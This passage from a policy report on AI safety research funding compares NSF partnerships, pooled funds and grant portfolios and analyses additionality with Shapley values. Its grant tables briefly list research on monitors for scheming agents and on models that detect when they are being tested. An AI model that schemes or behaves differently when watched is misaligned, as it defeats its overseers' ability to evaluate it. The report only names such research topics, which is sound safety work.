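That breadth left much of the programme's direction to applicants and reviewers. Most of the researchers it funded came from control theory, formal methods (the mathematical checking of software) or the study of computer-controlled machines, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Only one of NSF's summaries of the first 11 projects mentions generative AI by name. A donor worried mainly about advanced AI may have found this disappointing, or may have wanted exactly these specialists to start working on safety.

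NSF's call excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance, which made it harder for researchers to relabel work they were already doing. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers. When the grantees and other researchers met in February 2025, one of their four working groups covered attacks and defences.

NSF used its standard review process. A programme officer, usually with three to ten outside experts, assessed each proposal and made a recommendation to a division director. The donors could only observe and had no veto, but they could see proposals, panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed. They would also receive the grantees' annual and final reports. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

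The donors therefore gave up choosing the grants but learned a good deal about the field. A philanthropy that has read the rejected proposals and the expert comments on them is well placed to fund some of them itself, if its agreement with the agency allows. No published list of rejected proposals with expert comments is available to the funders of the AI Safety Fund's second round or to outside philanthropies.

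NSF spent $10.9 million on the first 11 projects, an average of about $991,000 each. Proposals were due on 26 May 2023, and *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reported two of the awards on 12 December, so the decisions took at most 200 days. This older public agency was not obviously slower than the newer funds, since the Alignment Project took 163 days and the AI Safety Fund's second round took more than 300.

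NSF chose more grantees after a second deadline in January 2024. It has since marked the programme page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, as archived. The page lists no successor and gives no reason for the archiving, but the programme may simply have ended on schedule, since the original call covered only two years. The workshop report refers to the 2023 and 2024 calls as the "first two iterations", which suggests that the workshop's organisers hoped for a third.

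### Amazon and research on fairness

NSF had already partnered with a company in 2019, when it opened a programme on fairness in AI "in collaboration with Amazon". According to *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*, a Seattle Times report reprinted by GovTech, each committed $10 million over three years. The first call offered up to $7.6 million, half of it from Amazon, for as many as nine projects.

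Amazon sold the kind of AI systems that grantees would study. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had recently found that its facial-recognition product was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin. Amazon objected to their methods and said they hadn't tested a more recent version of the product.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Nature* that technology companies were trying to shape the debate on AI ethics, and that work to make AI fair should be publicly funded, peer reviewed and open to civil society. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reports his argument and NSF's reply. Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington told the Seattle Times that companies in these partnerships were piggybacking on NSF's peer review. He also pointed out that researchers who refused Amazon's money to avoid a conflict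 of interest would have to stay out of a federal programme designed for their speciality.

Other researchers welcomed the money. Bill Howe, a colleague of Weber's, called it "really quite huge" because it was the first such programme expressly about fairness.

NSF replied that Amazon would have no role in selecting proposals and that the research would produce open-source tools, public datasets and widely accessible papers. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the grantee asked or agreed. The agency also argued that partnerships introduce university researchers to practical problems, and that many other companies and organisations would benefit from the results.

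The rules of NSF's 2019 call with Amazon gave the company no formal way to stop a critical project or suppress its findings. NSF barred Amazon from observing the review or receiving proposals, and would give it only totals, such as the number of proposals submitted and the number in each rating category. Grantees had to publish their results promptly, although they could delay some data and software while they filed for patents.

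Amazon had more power after selection, because it paid its share to each research team through its own contract or gift. It could require reports, calls and site visits, though NSF would instruct grantees not to give it confidential information. It also received a free, non-exclusive licence to inventions from the research. NSF spokesman Robert Margetta said the government had the same rights. Grantees had to attend two meetings a year, one at Amazon in Seattle. They also had to release their code under licences that let any company build it into closed products. They could not normally use the GNU General Public License, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their code.

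| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Fairness in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private partner | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Amazon |
| Role in selection | Observes | None |
| Access to proposals | Yes | No |
| Access to reviews | Yes, without reviewers' names | Totals only |
| Route of private money | Through NSF | Directly to each team |
| Project reports | Receives NSF's | May require its own |
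| Licence to inventions | None mentioned in the call | Free and non-exclusive |

NSF's reply is less convincing about the research agenda. The programme's stated goal was AI that people would readily accept and organisations would deploy, and every project had to be led by someone with computer science expertise and show "computational innovation". These conditions favoured a method for removing bias from a hiring tool over a legal study of whether employers should use such tools at all, whoever reviewed the proposals. NSF could have chosen them without Amazon, since the programme sat partly in its computing directorate, but they suited a company that sells AI. NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* presented technology companies' ability to apply the results quickly as an advantage.

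The reply also leaves Weber's objection unanswered. Applicants submitted one budget, and NSF and Amazon told the winners only afterwards how it would be divided. Researchers could not choose to take only the public share. Outsiders can't easily see the split either, because the budgets linked from NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* include only the agency's share.

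The partnership continued after the criticism. NSF issued further calls, announced awards in 2021 and 2022, and has since archived the programme. For the 2021 call, NSF lowered the maximum project budget from $1.25 million to $1 million, citing the expected number of applications and the funds available.

### The 2026 call on multi-agent safety

A philanthropy administers the $10 million joint call described earlier, which opened in June 2026, and a public agency is one of several partners. The call funds research on the risks that arise when many AI agents, built and run by different organisations, interact. The partners are Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's public Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). They have not published how much each is paying. Teams can apply for up to $300,000 for exploratory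 work or up to $1 million for larger projects, over one or two years.

Google DeepMind has a much larger role in this call than NSF allowed Amazon. The Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants that the parties supporting the call will consider their proposals. The published guidelines don't mention outside reviewers or say when a funder's staff must recuse themselves. If a team proposes to test how Google's agents behave in a group, Google employees might help judge the proposal. Another partner could still pay for the project, which is the main protection a joint call offers.

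Three of the funders also shaped the agenda through their own research. The call cites as its inspiration the thesis behind ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, a Cooperative AI Foundation report on multi-agent risks, and a Google DeepMind paper on advanced abilities emerging from networks of less capable systems. In a small field, the organisations with money to give are often those that have thought hardest about the problem, but a team that disagrees with all three documents will find it harder to write a proposal that fits the call.

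The result is sharper than NSF's broad call. In the research agenda that Schmidt Sciences published for the call, the partners divide the work into four parts:

- realistic test environments containing many agents
- the science of how groups of agents behave
- the systems agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments
- methods of overseeing and controlling groups of agents

They expect the later parts to build on the earlier ones, and encourage teams that build test environments to work with teams that need them. The formula-based rules described earlier handle such dependence badly. A joint call has a different problem, because one partner may pay for the test environment and another for the study that relies on it. If Schmidt Sciences paid for the environment and did not renew its one-year grant, the team running the study could lose its tools halfway through.

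Two of the agenda's limits happen to suit a large developer. It excludes technical work on who gets to deploy powerful agents and on the resulting concentration of power, which the partners call a distinct agenda. It also favours strengthening existing agent protocols over replacing them, because replacements would struggle against entrenched systems. Its example is A2A, which Google introduced. The reasoning is sensible, and the call invites researchers to attack such protocols, which could produce results Google doesn't welcome. Still, Google would probably benefit more from a study that made A2A safer than from one that designed a rival.

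Private administration also involves paperwork, since Schmidt Sciences has to confirm that a foreign institution is equivalent to an American charity, and a new check can take up to 90 days. For-profit companies can join projects but can't lead them. Applications closed in August, and the partners promised decisions in autumn 2026, but they list no grantees on their pages about the call.

### What agencies bring and what they cost

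Reviewers are probably the most valuable thing an agency offers. NSF said in 2019 that it handled about 55,000 proposals a year and funded about 11,000. It already knows whom to ask about an obscure branch of control theory, and universities have staff who know its forms. A new fund would need years to build up similar contacts with reviewers and familiarity among university staff. NSF also sends rejected applicants the full text of their anonymous reviews, whereas the Alignment Project gave no individual feedback to those it rejected at the first stage.

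An agency can also make a subject respectable to people outside the field. The 2025 workshop brought the programme's grantees together with specialists in machine-learning theory and language. Their report argues that companies give safety lower priority because it is hard to make money from, and that this makes it a good subject for publicly funded academics. Those academics stand to receive the grants, but economists make the same argument about public goods.

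Indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, reduce how much research a grant pays for. NSF set no special limit on them in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. If a university charges 50% on top of direct costs, a $1 million grant pays for about $667,000 of research. Under Schmidt Sciences' 10% cap, at least $900,000 goes to direct costs. The university still has to pay for its buildings, though, so it covers some of the difference from its other income.

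Even an agency that keeps to its schedule works in long cycles. The programme's two deadlines were almost eight months apart, so a researcher with an idea in June 2023 had to wait until January 2024 to submit it. Projects could run for four years, which suits mathematical work on guarantees better than tests of a particular AI model. Only American institutions could apply, while the 2026 call accepts teams from anywhere.

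The law limits what a donor can ask for in return. An American federal agency generally needs permission from Congress to keep private money, and must otherwise hand it to the Treasury. This stops agencies from using donors to escape Congress's control of their budgets. NSF's founding act lets it keep donations, but the only restriction a donor may attach is that the money further one or more of the agency's general purposes. A donor could hardly demand a veto or name a laboratory under those terms, which may be why the philanthropies were only observers. Amazon's money went straight to the researchers, so it could come with a licence and reporting duties that would have been difficult to attach to a gift to NSF.

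Treasury rules require British government departments, including the one that hosts the Alignment Project, to register the gifts they receive and to treat sponsorship as a gift. Departments also generally need authority from the Treasury and Parliament to spend outside income. A joint call can largely avoid these rules if each partner pays its own grantees, because no company money then has to enter a public agency's accounts.

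Political risk is harder to limit by contract. When the Amazon programme began, the government was proposing to cut more than $1 billion from NSF's budget of nearly $8.1 billion, which lent some support to Benkler's warning against relying on industry to fill gaps in public funding. In April 2025, under a new administration, NSF began cancelling existing grants that it judged no longer matched its priorities. Many of these grants concerned diversity or misinformation. The 2019 fairness call had asked for research on bias and inclusivity and strongly encouraged plans to broaden participation in computing, language that could have put a grant at risk in 2025.

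When a public agency cancels a grant, the effect on the project depends on how the private money reaches it. NSF and Amazon each managed their own awards, so a team that lost its NSF grant could in principle have kept Amazon's half. In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the donors' money was part of the NSF grant, so a cancellation would have stopped both.

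## What the pools funded: a comparison of grant lists

In the earlier example of vetoes, a shared glossary beat three better proposals: P, a test of whether a company's models behave differently when watched; Q, a study of a safety rule that parliament is considering; and R, engineering tools that industry might pay for anyway. The published grants of the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project give some idea of which kinds of proposal real pools fund.

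### Sorting the grants

The sorting below relies on each grant's title and, where there is one, its published summary.

- **Subject** is the main topic. A grant on hacking by AI agents counts as cybersecurity, the narrower of its two topics.
- **Theory** means that the main promised product is a proof, a mathematical model or a statistical framework. **Experiment** covers tests, datasets and working systems.
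- A grant **could hurt a contributor** if it sets out to measure or detect a fault or dangerous ability in AI models like those that companies sell, or to check whether a common safeguard works.
- **Unclear** means that the wording doesn't settle the question.

The Frontier Model Forum lists all 11 grants from the AI Safety Fund's second round. For the Alignment Project, this comparison covers only ten of the 60 grants, which are reported in four announcements. The UK AI Security Institute describes three projects, and Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four led by Canadian researchers. Two more appear in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's management science and engineering department, and one appears in *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), from ELLIS Institute Tübingen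 in Germany.

| Recipient | Topic | Subject | Kind | Could hurt a contributor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Safety Fund** | | | | |
| Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming agents | AI agents | Experiment | Yes |
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting biological threats | Biosecurity | Experiment | No |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | AI agents | Unclear | No |
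| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biological risks | Biosecurity | Experiment | Yes |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and their adversaries | General testing | Experiment | Yes |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-designed experiments | General testing | Experiment | Unclear |
| Morgan State University | People's cybersecurity work with and without AI | Cybersecurity | Experiment | Unclear |
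| Nemesys Insights | Industrial control systems, and how much AI helps people | Cybersecurity | Experiment | Yes |
| SecureBio | Agents' ability to do tasks that enable large-scale harm | AI agents | Experiment | Yes |
| University of Illinois | Cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers | Cybersecurity | Experiment | Yes |
| University of Toronto | Sanctions within groups of agents | AI agents | Experiment | No |
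| **Alignment Project** | | | | |
| LawZero | An AI system meant to be safe by design | Safer designs and rules | Experiment | No |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Economics of incentives and information | Safer designs and rules | Theory | No |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | More predictable training | How AI learns | Experiment | No |
| Jin | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of agents | AI agents | Theory | No |
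| Kong | Whether corrective training is a trustworthy safeguard | How AI learns | Theory | Yes |
| Kahn | Physics data for testing theories of learning | How AI learns | Experiment | No |
| Jiang | Estimating very rare failures | General testing | Theory | Yes |
| Van Roy | How training can produce a dangerous system | How AI learns | Theory | No |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | Data that reflect honest human preferences | How AI learns | Unclear | No |
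| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Models' awareness of being tested | General testing | Experiment | Yes |

The announcement of the AI Safety Fund's first round does not list the grantees. The Frontier Model Forum describes the 12 grants collectively as research on new ways to evaluate frontier models' abilities and risks. If that description fits every grant, each funded an experiment whose results could hurt a contributor to the fund, and at least 18 of the 23 grants over the two rounds would be of this kind.

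The counts below also include ARIA's Safeguarded AI, a programme with a single funder that grew out of one programme director's thesis. Its column covers 18 awards from the programme's theory strand, listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*.

| | AI Safety Fund, second round (11) | Alignment Project (10 of 60) | Safeguarded AI, theory strand (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 0 | 0 |
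| AI agents | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| General testing | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| How AI learns | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Safer designs and rules | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mathematical modelling and proof | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| **Theory / experiment / unclear** | 0 / 10 / 1 | 5 / 4 / 1 | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| **Could hurt an AI company: yes / no / unclear** | 6 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 7 / 0 | 0 / 18 / 0 |

The Alignment Project column is the weakest because it covers only ten of the 60 grants, and those ten were not chosen at random. The Institute picked three of them to show the portfolio's range, and the recipients' employers or funders publicised the other seven. Even in a random sample of ten, finding three grants that could hurt a contributor would be compatible, at the 95% level, with anywhere from 5 to 37 such grants among the 60.

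### Research that could hurt a contributor

Both pools paid for research that could embarrass the companies backing them. The Alignment Project funded a study closely related to proposal P, the Tübingen study of models that can detect when they are being tested. ELLIS Institute Tübingen says the grant supports five full-time researchers for two years and that they will release their results openly.

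DSIT, the British government department behind the Alignment Project, is funding that study, so no company had to spend its own money on it. This is the outcome one would hope for when a project needs only one willing funder. DSIT also committed for far longer than the four to six months the Institute had recommended for projects it funded directly. But this is one case, and without the funders' scores it's impossible to tell whether any company objected.

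The AI Safety Fund has the larger share of potentially embarrassing grants, even though AI companies govern its host. This is largely because the fund's purpose is to evaluate models, so it will mostly pay people to look for problems in them. Some of those problems are also fairly easy for a developer to accept. A finding that a model could help with hacking is bad publicity, but it also shows that the model is capable, and the company can respond by adding a safeguard.

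In a project for the Alignment Project, Kong is investigating whether corrective training can be trusted to fix misbehaviour that appears after a model's release, or whether, as Brooks puts it, "more fundamental safeguards are required". Developers rely heavily on further training to correct their models. If Kong finds that it can't be trusted, they would have to rethink much more than one product.

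The sorting rule misses some indirect effects on contributors. LawZero's design is meant to avoid the hidden agendas that might arise in more autonomous systems. If it worked, regulators or customers might ask why companies still sold the riskier kind. Silverstein and Ganguli's project could save developers money. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the project will test whether a technical change can make training faster, improve performance and make the outcome of training easier to predict. The project is therefore fairly close to proposal R, although its larger aim is safety.

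### Breadth in the Alignment Project

The range of the Alignment Project's grants is the best evidence that pooling money did not limit it to bland choices. OpenAI lists computational complexity, economics, cognitive science and cryptography among the fund's topics. A committee looking only for inoffensive projects would probably not have funded research involving simulated data from high-energy physics. OpenAI, one of the contributors, also wanted unusual research, and argued for supporting work that would still matter if today's dominant methods did not scale as expected.

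But unusual research isn't necessarily controversial. A theorem about a game between a person and an AI system doesn't refer to any company's product, and it may be years before anyone can apply it, so a company can support such work enthusiastically without risking much. The Alignment Project's theory grants are therefore good evidence that it didn't limit itself to obvious choices, but much weaker evidence that its contributors would tolerate research they disliked.

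Breadth may also be a way to avoid choosing between approaches. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". The UK AI Security Institute was also open to problems it hadn't listed, and the Tübingen team could name six of the project's research areas that its one study would advance. If the Institute had strong views about which approach was most likely to work, it could have made a few large grants instead of 60 smaller ones.

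However, a single funder may also spread its money across many topics, which is sensible when nobody knows which approach will work. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety research offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, and it had no coalition to satisfy. The call doesn't belong in the table because it lists what the funder hoped to fund rather than the grants it made. Still, it suggests that a long list of topics is poor evidence of compromise between contributors.

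Some of the awards suggest where the Alignment Project's breadth came from. In its agenda, the UK AI Security Institute, which hosts the project, asked whether robust mechanism design could help with AI systems that take unforeseen actions. Robust mechanism design is the study of rules that still work when their designer knows little about the participants, and the Institute cited a 2005 paper on it by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. The two economists and their colleagues later won funding for a project on mechanism and information design. They may have applied because the agenda mentioned them, or the Institute may have approached them. Either way, this unusual grant seems to owe more to the Institute's researchers than to bargaining among contributors.

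The four Canadian grants belong instead to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Both bodies contribute to the coalition. All four grants went to researchers at Canadian universities, three of whom already held CIFAR AI chairs. Each project receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Here the Alignment Project worked much like a joint call, with a contributor supporting researchers in its own country. Some of the portfolio's variety may come from funders each following their own interests rather than from drift.

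### The AI Safety Fund's turn to biosecurity and cybersecurity

Judging by their titles, five of the AI Safety Fund's 11 second-round grants are on biosecurity or cybersecurity. The number rises to seven with the grants to FutureHouse, which works on AI for biology, and SecureBio, which specializes in biosecurity although its grant's title doesn't mention biology.

One explanation is that the contributors agreed on the most serious dangers. A biological weapon made with a model's help could kill a great many people, and outside specialists know things about pathogens that AI companies may not. A less flattering explanation is that these subjects are uncontroversial. In most of these scenarios, an outsider misuses the product, so the research raises few questions about whether the company should have built it.

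Safeguarded AI is some evidence for the first explanation. Its director didn't have to satisfy a coalition, yet the programme now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, and its open funding call is on cybersecurity. The subject is probably not just a compromise, since it attracts both a pool and a programme built on one person's thesis.

The grant titles give a small hint in the other direction. The fund's December 2024 call covered AI agents and synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video made by AI. Four of the 11 titles are mainly about agents, but none mentions synthetic content. That subject involves products the contributors sell, and deepfakes are politically awkward, but perhaps the proposals were weaker.

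### One funder with one thesis

Safeguarded AI is the narrowest of the three portfolios. Its theory teams are designing mathematical languages in which people, and later AI systems, can describe part of the world, state what counts as safe, and write a proof certificate. A proof certificate is an argument, which a computer can check quickly, that a controller will meet its safety specification if the description of the world is right. ARIA wants the teams to produce one dissertation-length definition of these languages for the rest of the programme to use.

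Neither pool asked its grantees to build one thing together. A joint product lets funders support pieces that are worth little alone, but it also makes the work depend much more on the original idea. If real systems cannot be described accurately enough, much of the work loses its purpose, although some of the mathematics may be useful elsewhere.

ARIA's list also arguably has the most unusual ideas. Six of the 18 titles refer to category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies structures and the relationships between them. One award, for "Philosophical Applied Category Theory", went to David Corfield, an independent researcher. Three funders with different priorities would probably not all have chosen that project. The Alignment Project grants described above went to unusual fields, but mostly to people with established reputations, including professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford.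 Its less prominent winners may be among the other 50.

A single funder can also change its mind without renegotiating with partners. In its original thesis, ARIA promised a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, where full deployment might be worth billions of pounds. It now emphasises agents that verify critical systems, which is a noticeable change. ARIA has also hedged by making smaller awards outside the main programme. *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists these awards, which include work on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn.

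Pooling is only one of the differences between these programmes. ARIA recruits directors to pursue ambitious theses, and would probably have backed unusual mathematics even with a funding partner. The AI Safety Fund promised from the start to fund evaluations, so its lack of theory grants would be unsurprising however many funders contributed. A fair test of pooling's effect would need the same host to run two programmes with the same purpose, one pooled and one not.

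### What is absent from all three

None of the 39 grants is mainly about how AI companies behave. None funds a study of whether developers keep their safety promises, for example, or of what would make a company stop a training run. Bergemann and Morris come closest, since they hope to give policymakers principled tools for governing AI, but they study how AI systems behave. None of the grants is comparable to Proposal Q, which is about a safety rule before parliament.

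The funds' technical purposes partly explain this. A host may also fund other subjects through other programmes. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, announced 20 separate grants of up to £200,000 in *Strengthening AI resilience* to protect infrastructure and social systems from AI-related risks. Those grants also leave out the companies' conduct.

None of the 21 pooled grants is mainly about interpretability either, although LawZero and the Tübingen team both touch on it. Contributors' objections are unlikely to explain this, because AI companies do a great deal of interpretability research themselves. The funds may have left interpretability to the companies, or the Alignment Project's other 50 grants may include projects on it.

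Applicants also select themselves. A legal scholar who read an agenda arranged around cryptography, game theory and statistics might reasonably have decided not to apply. If few people proposed to study AI companies, the gap reflects the calls and who answered them, but drift becomes a more plausible explanation if many did and the funds rejected every proposal. The two funds could help outsiders tell which happened by publishing the number of rejected proposals on each subject, without naming applicants.

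## Whether pooled money is additional: budgets and statistics

Some of the research the two pools paid for might have gone ahead without them, because other funding for AI safety has become much easier to find. Most of the recent growth in this funding comes from one philanthropy.

### One large funder and two small pools

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it said it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project together total about $48 million since 2023, roughly a seventh of what Coefficient Giving committed that month.

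Coefficient's totals include training programmes and other work that the pools don't fund. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports narrower figures for its technical AI safety team, which gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is still more than four times the Alignment Project's total. The speed of this growth seems to have surprised even Coefficient, whose chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

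Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research, partly by using AI to automate the work. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, which is three times the size of the Alignment Project. The other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project took far longer to choose its grantees, though Coefficient had only one organisation to judge.

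These sums weaken the argument that AI safety needs pooled funds to reach scale, because a single funder can now pay for several programmes the size of the Alignment Project. The argument still holds for a small foundation or a ministry with £1 million, which can't afford specialist staff of its own.

Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its work and expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones. In the neutrality result, funders with money to spare offset one another's gifts, but a funder that lacks the staff to assess more proposals can't support every project that a pool leaves unfunded. A pool with its own reviewers may therefore support research that Coefficient would not have had time to assess. This advantage may be limited, since Coefficient's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025 and the Alignment Project made 60.

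Pools can also bring in government money, which is less exposed to a crash in AI shares than donations from AI wealth are, although a crash could squeeze public budgets too. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

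### Funds that other donors can join

Coefficient runs pooled funds itself. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all causes. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, which was more than double the amount from other donors the previous year. Coefficient changed its name partly to reflect its work with many donors, and the team that works with them grew from two people to ten.

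Coefficient's staff choose the grants for its AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, so it is the type of fund that donors influence mainly by deciding whether to join. A typical grant needs approval only from the person who investigated it and one other person. Outside donors therefore have no obvious way to veto a grant, which should keep the fund from drifting toward only those grants that every donor accepts.

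Fungibility is harder to avoid. Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to make the last dollar in each of its funds do equal good, moving money towards any fund where a dollar would do more. Suppose its AI fund and its global health fund each have $100 million, the last dollar does equal good in both, and returns fall at the same rate as each grows. If an outside donor then gives $10 million for AI, the last dollar there does slightly less good, so a strict application of the rule would move $5 million of Good Ventures' money from AI to health. The donor's gift would therefore raise total AI spending by only $5 million.

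Coefficient probably doesn't behave so mechanically. Berger wants it to focus less on these marginal comparisons as its budgets grow, though he also writes that it still faces some zero-sum decisions between funds. A donor who cares only about AI safety would benefit from asking how Coefficient sets the fund's budget before outside gifts arrive.

### Money from the AI companies' shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder than Coefficient. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It granted about $41 million across all causes that year, not much more than the Alignment Project's funding.

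In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation set a goal of investing at least $1 billion over the following year. By August it said it was well on its way, but its team was still small and it was hiring for more than 20 roles. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes over $130 million of grants that the Foundation was finalising in four areas: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models. The Foundation has not published how much each area will get, but an equal split would give model safety about $33 million. It expects to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead".

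Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's restructuring. The exceptions are Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026, and Zico Kolter, the adviser to the Alignment Project. The Foundation says it operates independently. Because the boards overlap, outsiders assessing additionality should count the two bodies' giving together. If the company stopped making grants like its £5.6 million one because the Foundation had started making them, the Foundation's new grants would overstate what OpenAI as a whole had added.

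In October 2026 Anthropic proposed putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Olson (2026) calculates in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the first 5% would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion. By late October the company had not decided how to govern the fund or who would receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

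Anthropic's new fund may do little for outside safety research. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its main example of a possible use for the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Donations from Anthropic's co-founders and employees may matter more to outside researchers than the fund does. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company matched some early employees' donations at three to one.

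### What OpenAI's £5.6 million added

At the Alignment Project's mean award of £450,000, OpenAI's £5.6 million covers about 12 of the 60 projects. The number it added depends on the share, r, that somebody else would have replaced:

additional projects = £5.6 million × (1 − r) ÷ £450,000

| If OpenAI had not contributed | Replaced | Added to the pool | Additional projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would have replaced the money | £0 | £5.6 million | About 12 |
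| Another donor would have replaced half | £2.8 million | £2.8 million | About 6 |
| The government would have replaced all of it | £5.6 million | £0 | None |

The public record fits the first row better than the last. If the government had £5.6 million ready to fill a gap, it could have spent it on the 41 shortlisted proposals that the Institute rejected, or on the abandoned second round. But those proposals may have been weaker, and a minister might find money to finish a round already under way but not to start another.

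Even the first row could overstate the effect on research. Some of the 12 teams might have found another funder, a serious possibility given how fast Coefficient's budget is growing. If four had done so, OpenAI's money would have made eight projects possible. If OpenAI cut other safety grants by £2 million to pay for its contribution, spending across the field rose by only £3.6 million, which would also fund about eight average projects.

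The extra projects are also probably weaker than average. If the Institute funded its best proposals first, the additional money would have gone to those nearest the cut-off.

In the last row, the government still has the £5.6 million it would otherwise have spent. If it put that money into testing AI models, AI safety would gain even though the Alignment Project did not. If it spent the money outside AI safety, on roads for example, OpenAI's contribution would in effect have paid for that spending.

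### Several funders, one project

Suppose a ministry, a philanthropy and a company each pay £150,000 towards a £450,000 project that needs all three contributions. Each can truthfully report that the project would not have happened without its money, so a reader who adds up their annual reports will count three projects instead of one. But if a fourth funder had been ready to replace any of the three, no single contribution was strictly necessary, and the reader will count no projects.

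Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divide the credit so that the shares add up to exactly one project. Imagine that the funders join one at a time, and give the credit to whichever funder's arrival makes the project possible. A funder's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining. For n funders it is

φᵢ = the sum, over every group S that leaves out funder i, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

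Here s is the number of funders in S, and v(S) is the number of projects that S could fund by itself. The fraction with factorials is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before funder i.

When all three funders are essential, each gets a third. The split is less obvious if the ministry offers up to £300,000 and the other two offer up to £150,000 each. The ministry and either partner can reach £450,000, but the philanthropy and the company can't reach it without the ministry.

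| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes the project possible |
|---|---|
| Ministry, philanthropy, company | Philanthropy |
| Ministry, company, philanthropy | Company |
| Philanthropy, ministry, company | Ministry |
| Company, ministry, philanthropy | Ministry |
| Philanthropy, company, ministry | Ministry |
| Company, philanthropy, ministry | Ministry |

The ministry gets two thirds of the credit and the other two funders get a sixth each. If credit were divided by the money offered, the shares would be a half, a quarter and a quarter. If credit depended only on whether the project would survive without a given funder, the ministry would get all of it and the others none.

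Shapley values divide credit among funders but don't measure additionality. If the government would have replaced all of OpenAI's money, either funder could have paid for the 12 projects. Whichever joins first gets credit for all 12 and the other gets none, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of six, although OpenAI's contribution added no projects. A company deciding where its next pound will do most good should consider how many projects it would add, which here is zero. Shapley values are more useful in a report on who achieved what, because they let readers add up different funders' claims. But if both funders decide by additionality, free-riding can leave the projects without money.

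The values also depend on who counts as a participant. Even if nobody would have replaced OpenAI's money, those 12 projects also needed the Institute to find and select them. If both count as essential, each gets credit for six projects. If the researchers count as a third essential party, each gets credit for four. Funders' annual reports seldom divide the credit that way.

### Evidence from health aid

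Nobody has measured how much other spending AI safety pools displace. The best statistics on fungibility come from health aid, where donors have long suspected that governments cut their own health budgets when they receive aid.

In *Public financing of health in developing countries*, Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) gathered all the data they could find on what governments in developing countries spent on health from domestic sources. They tested how this spending varied with national income, the size of government, HIV prevalence, debt relief and health aid between 1995 and 2006. They treated aid to governments separately from aid to charities and other non-governmental bodies.

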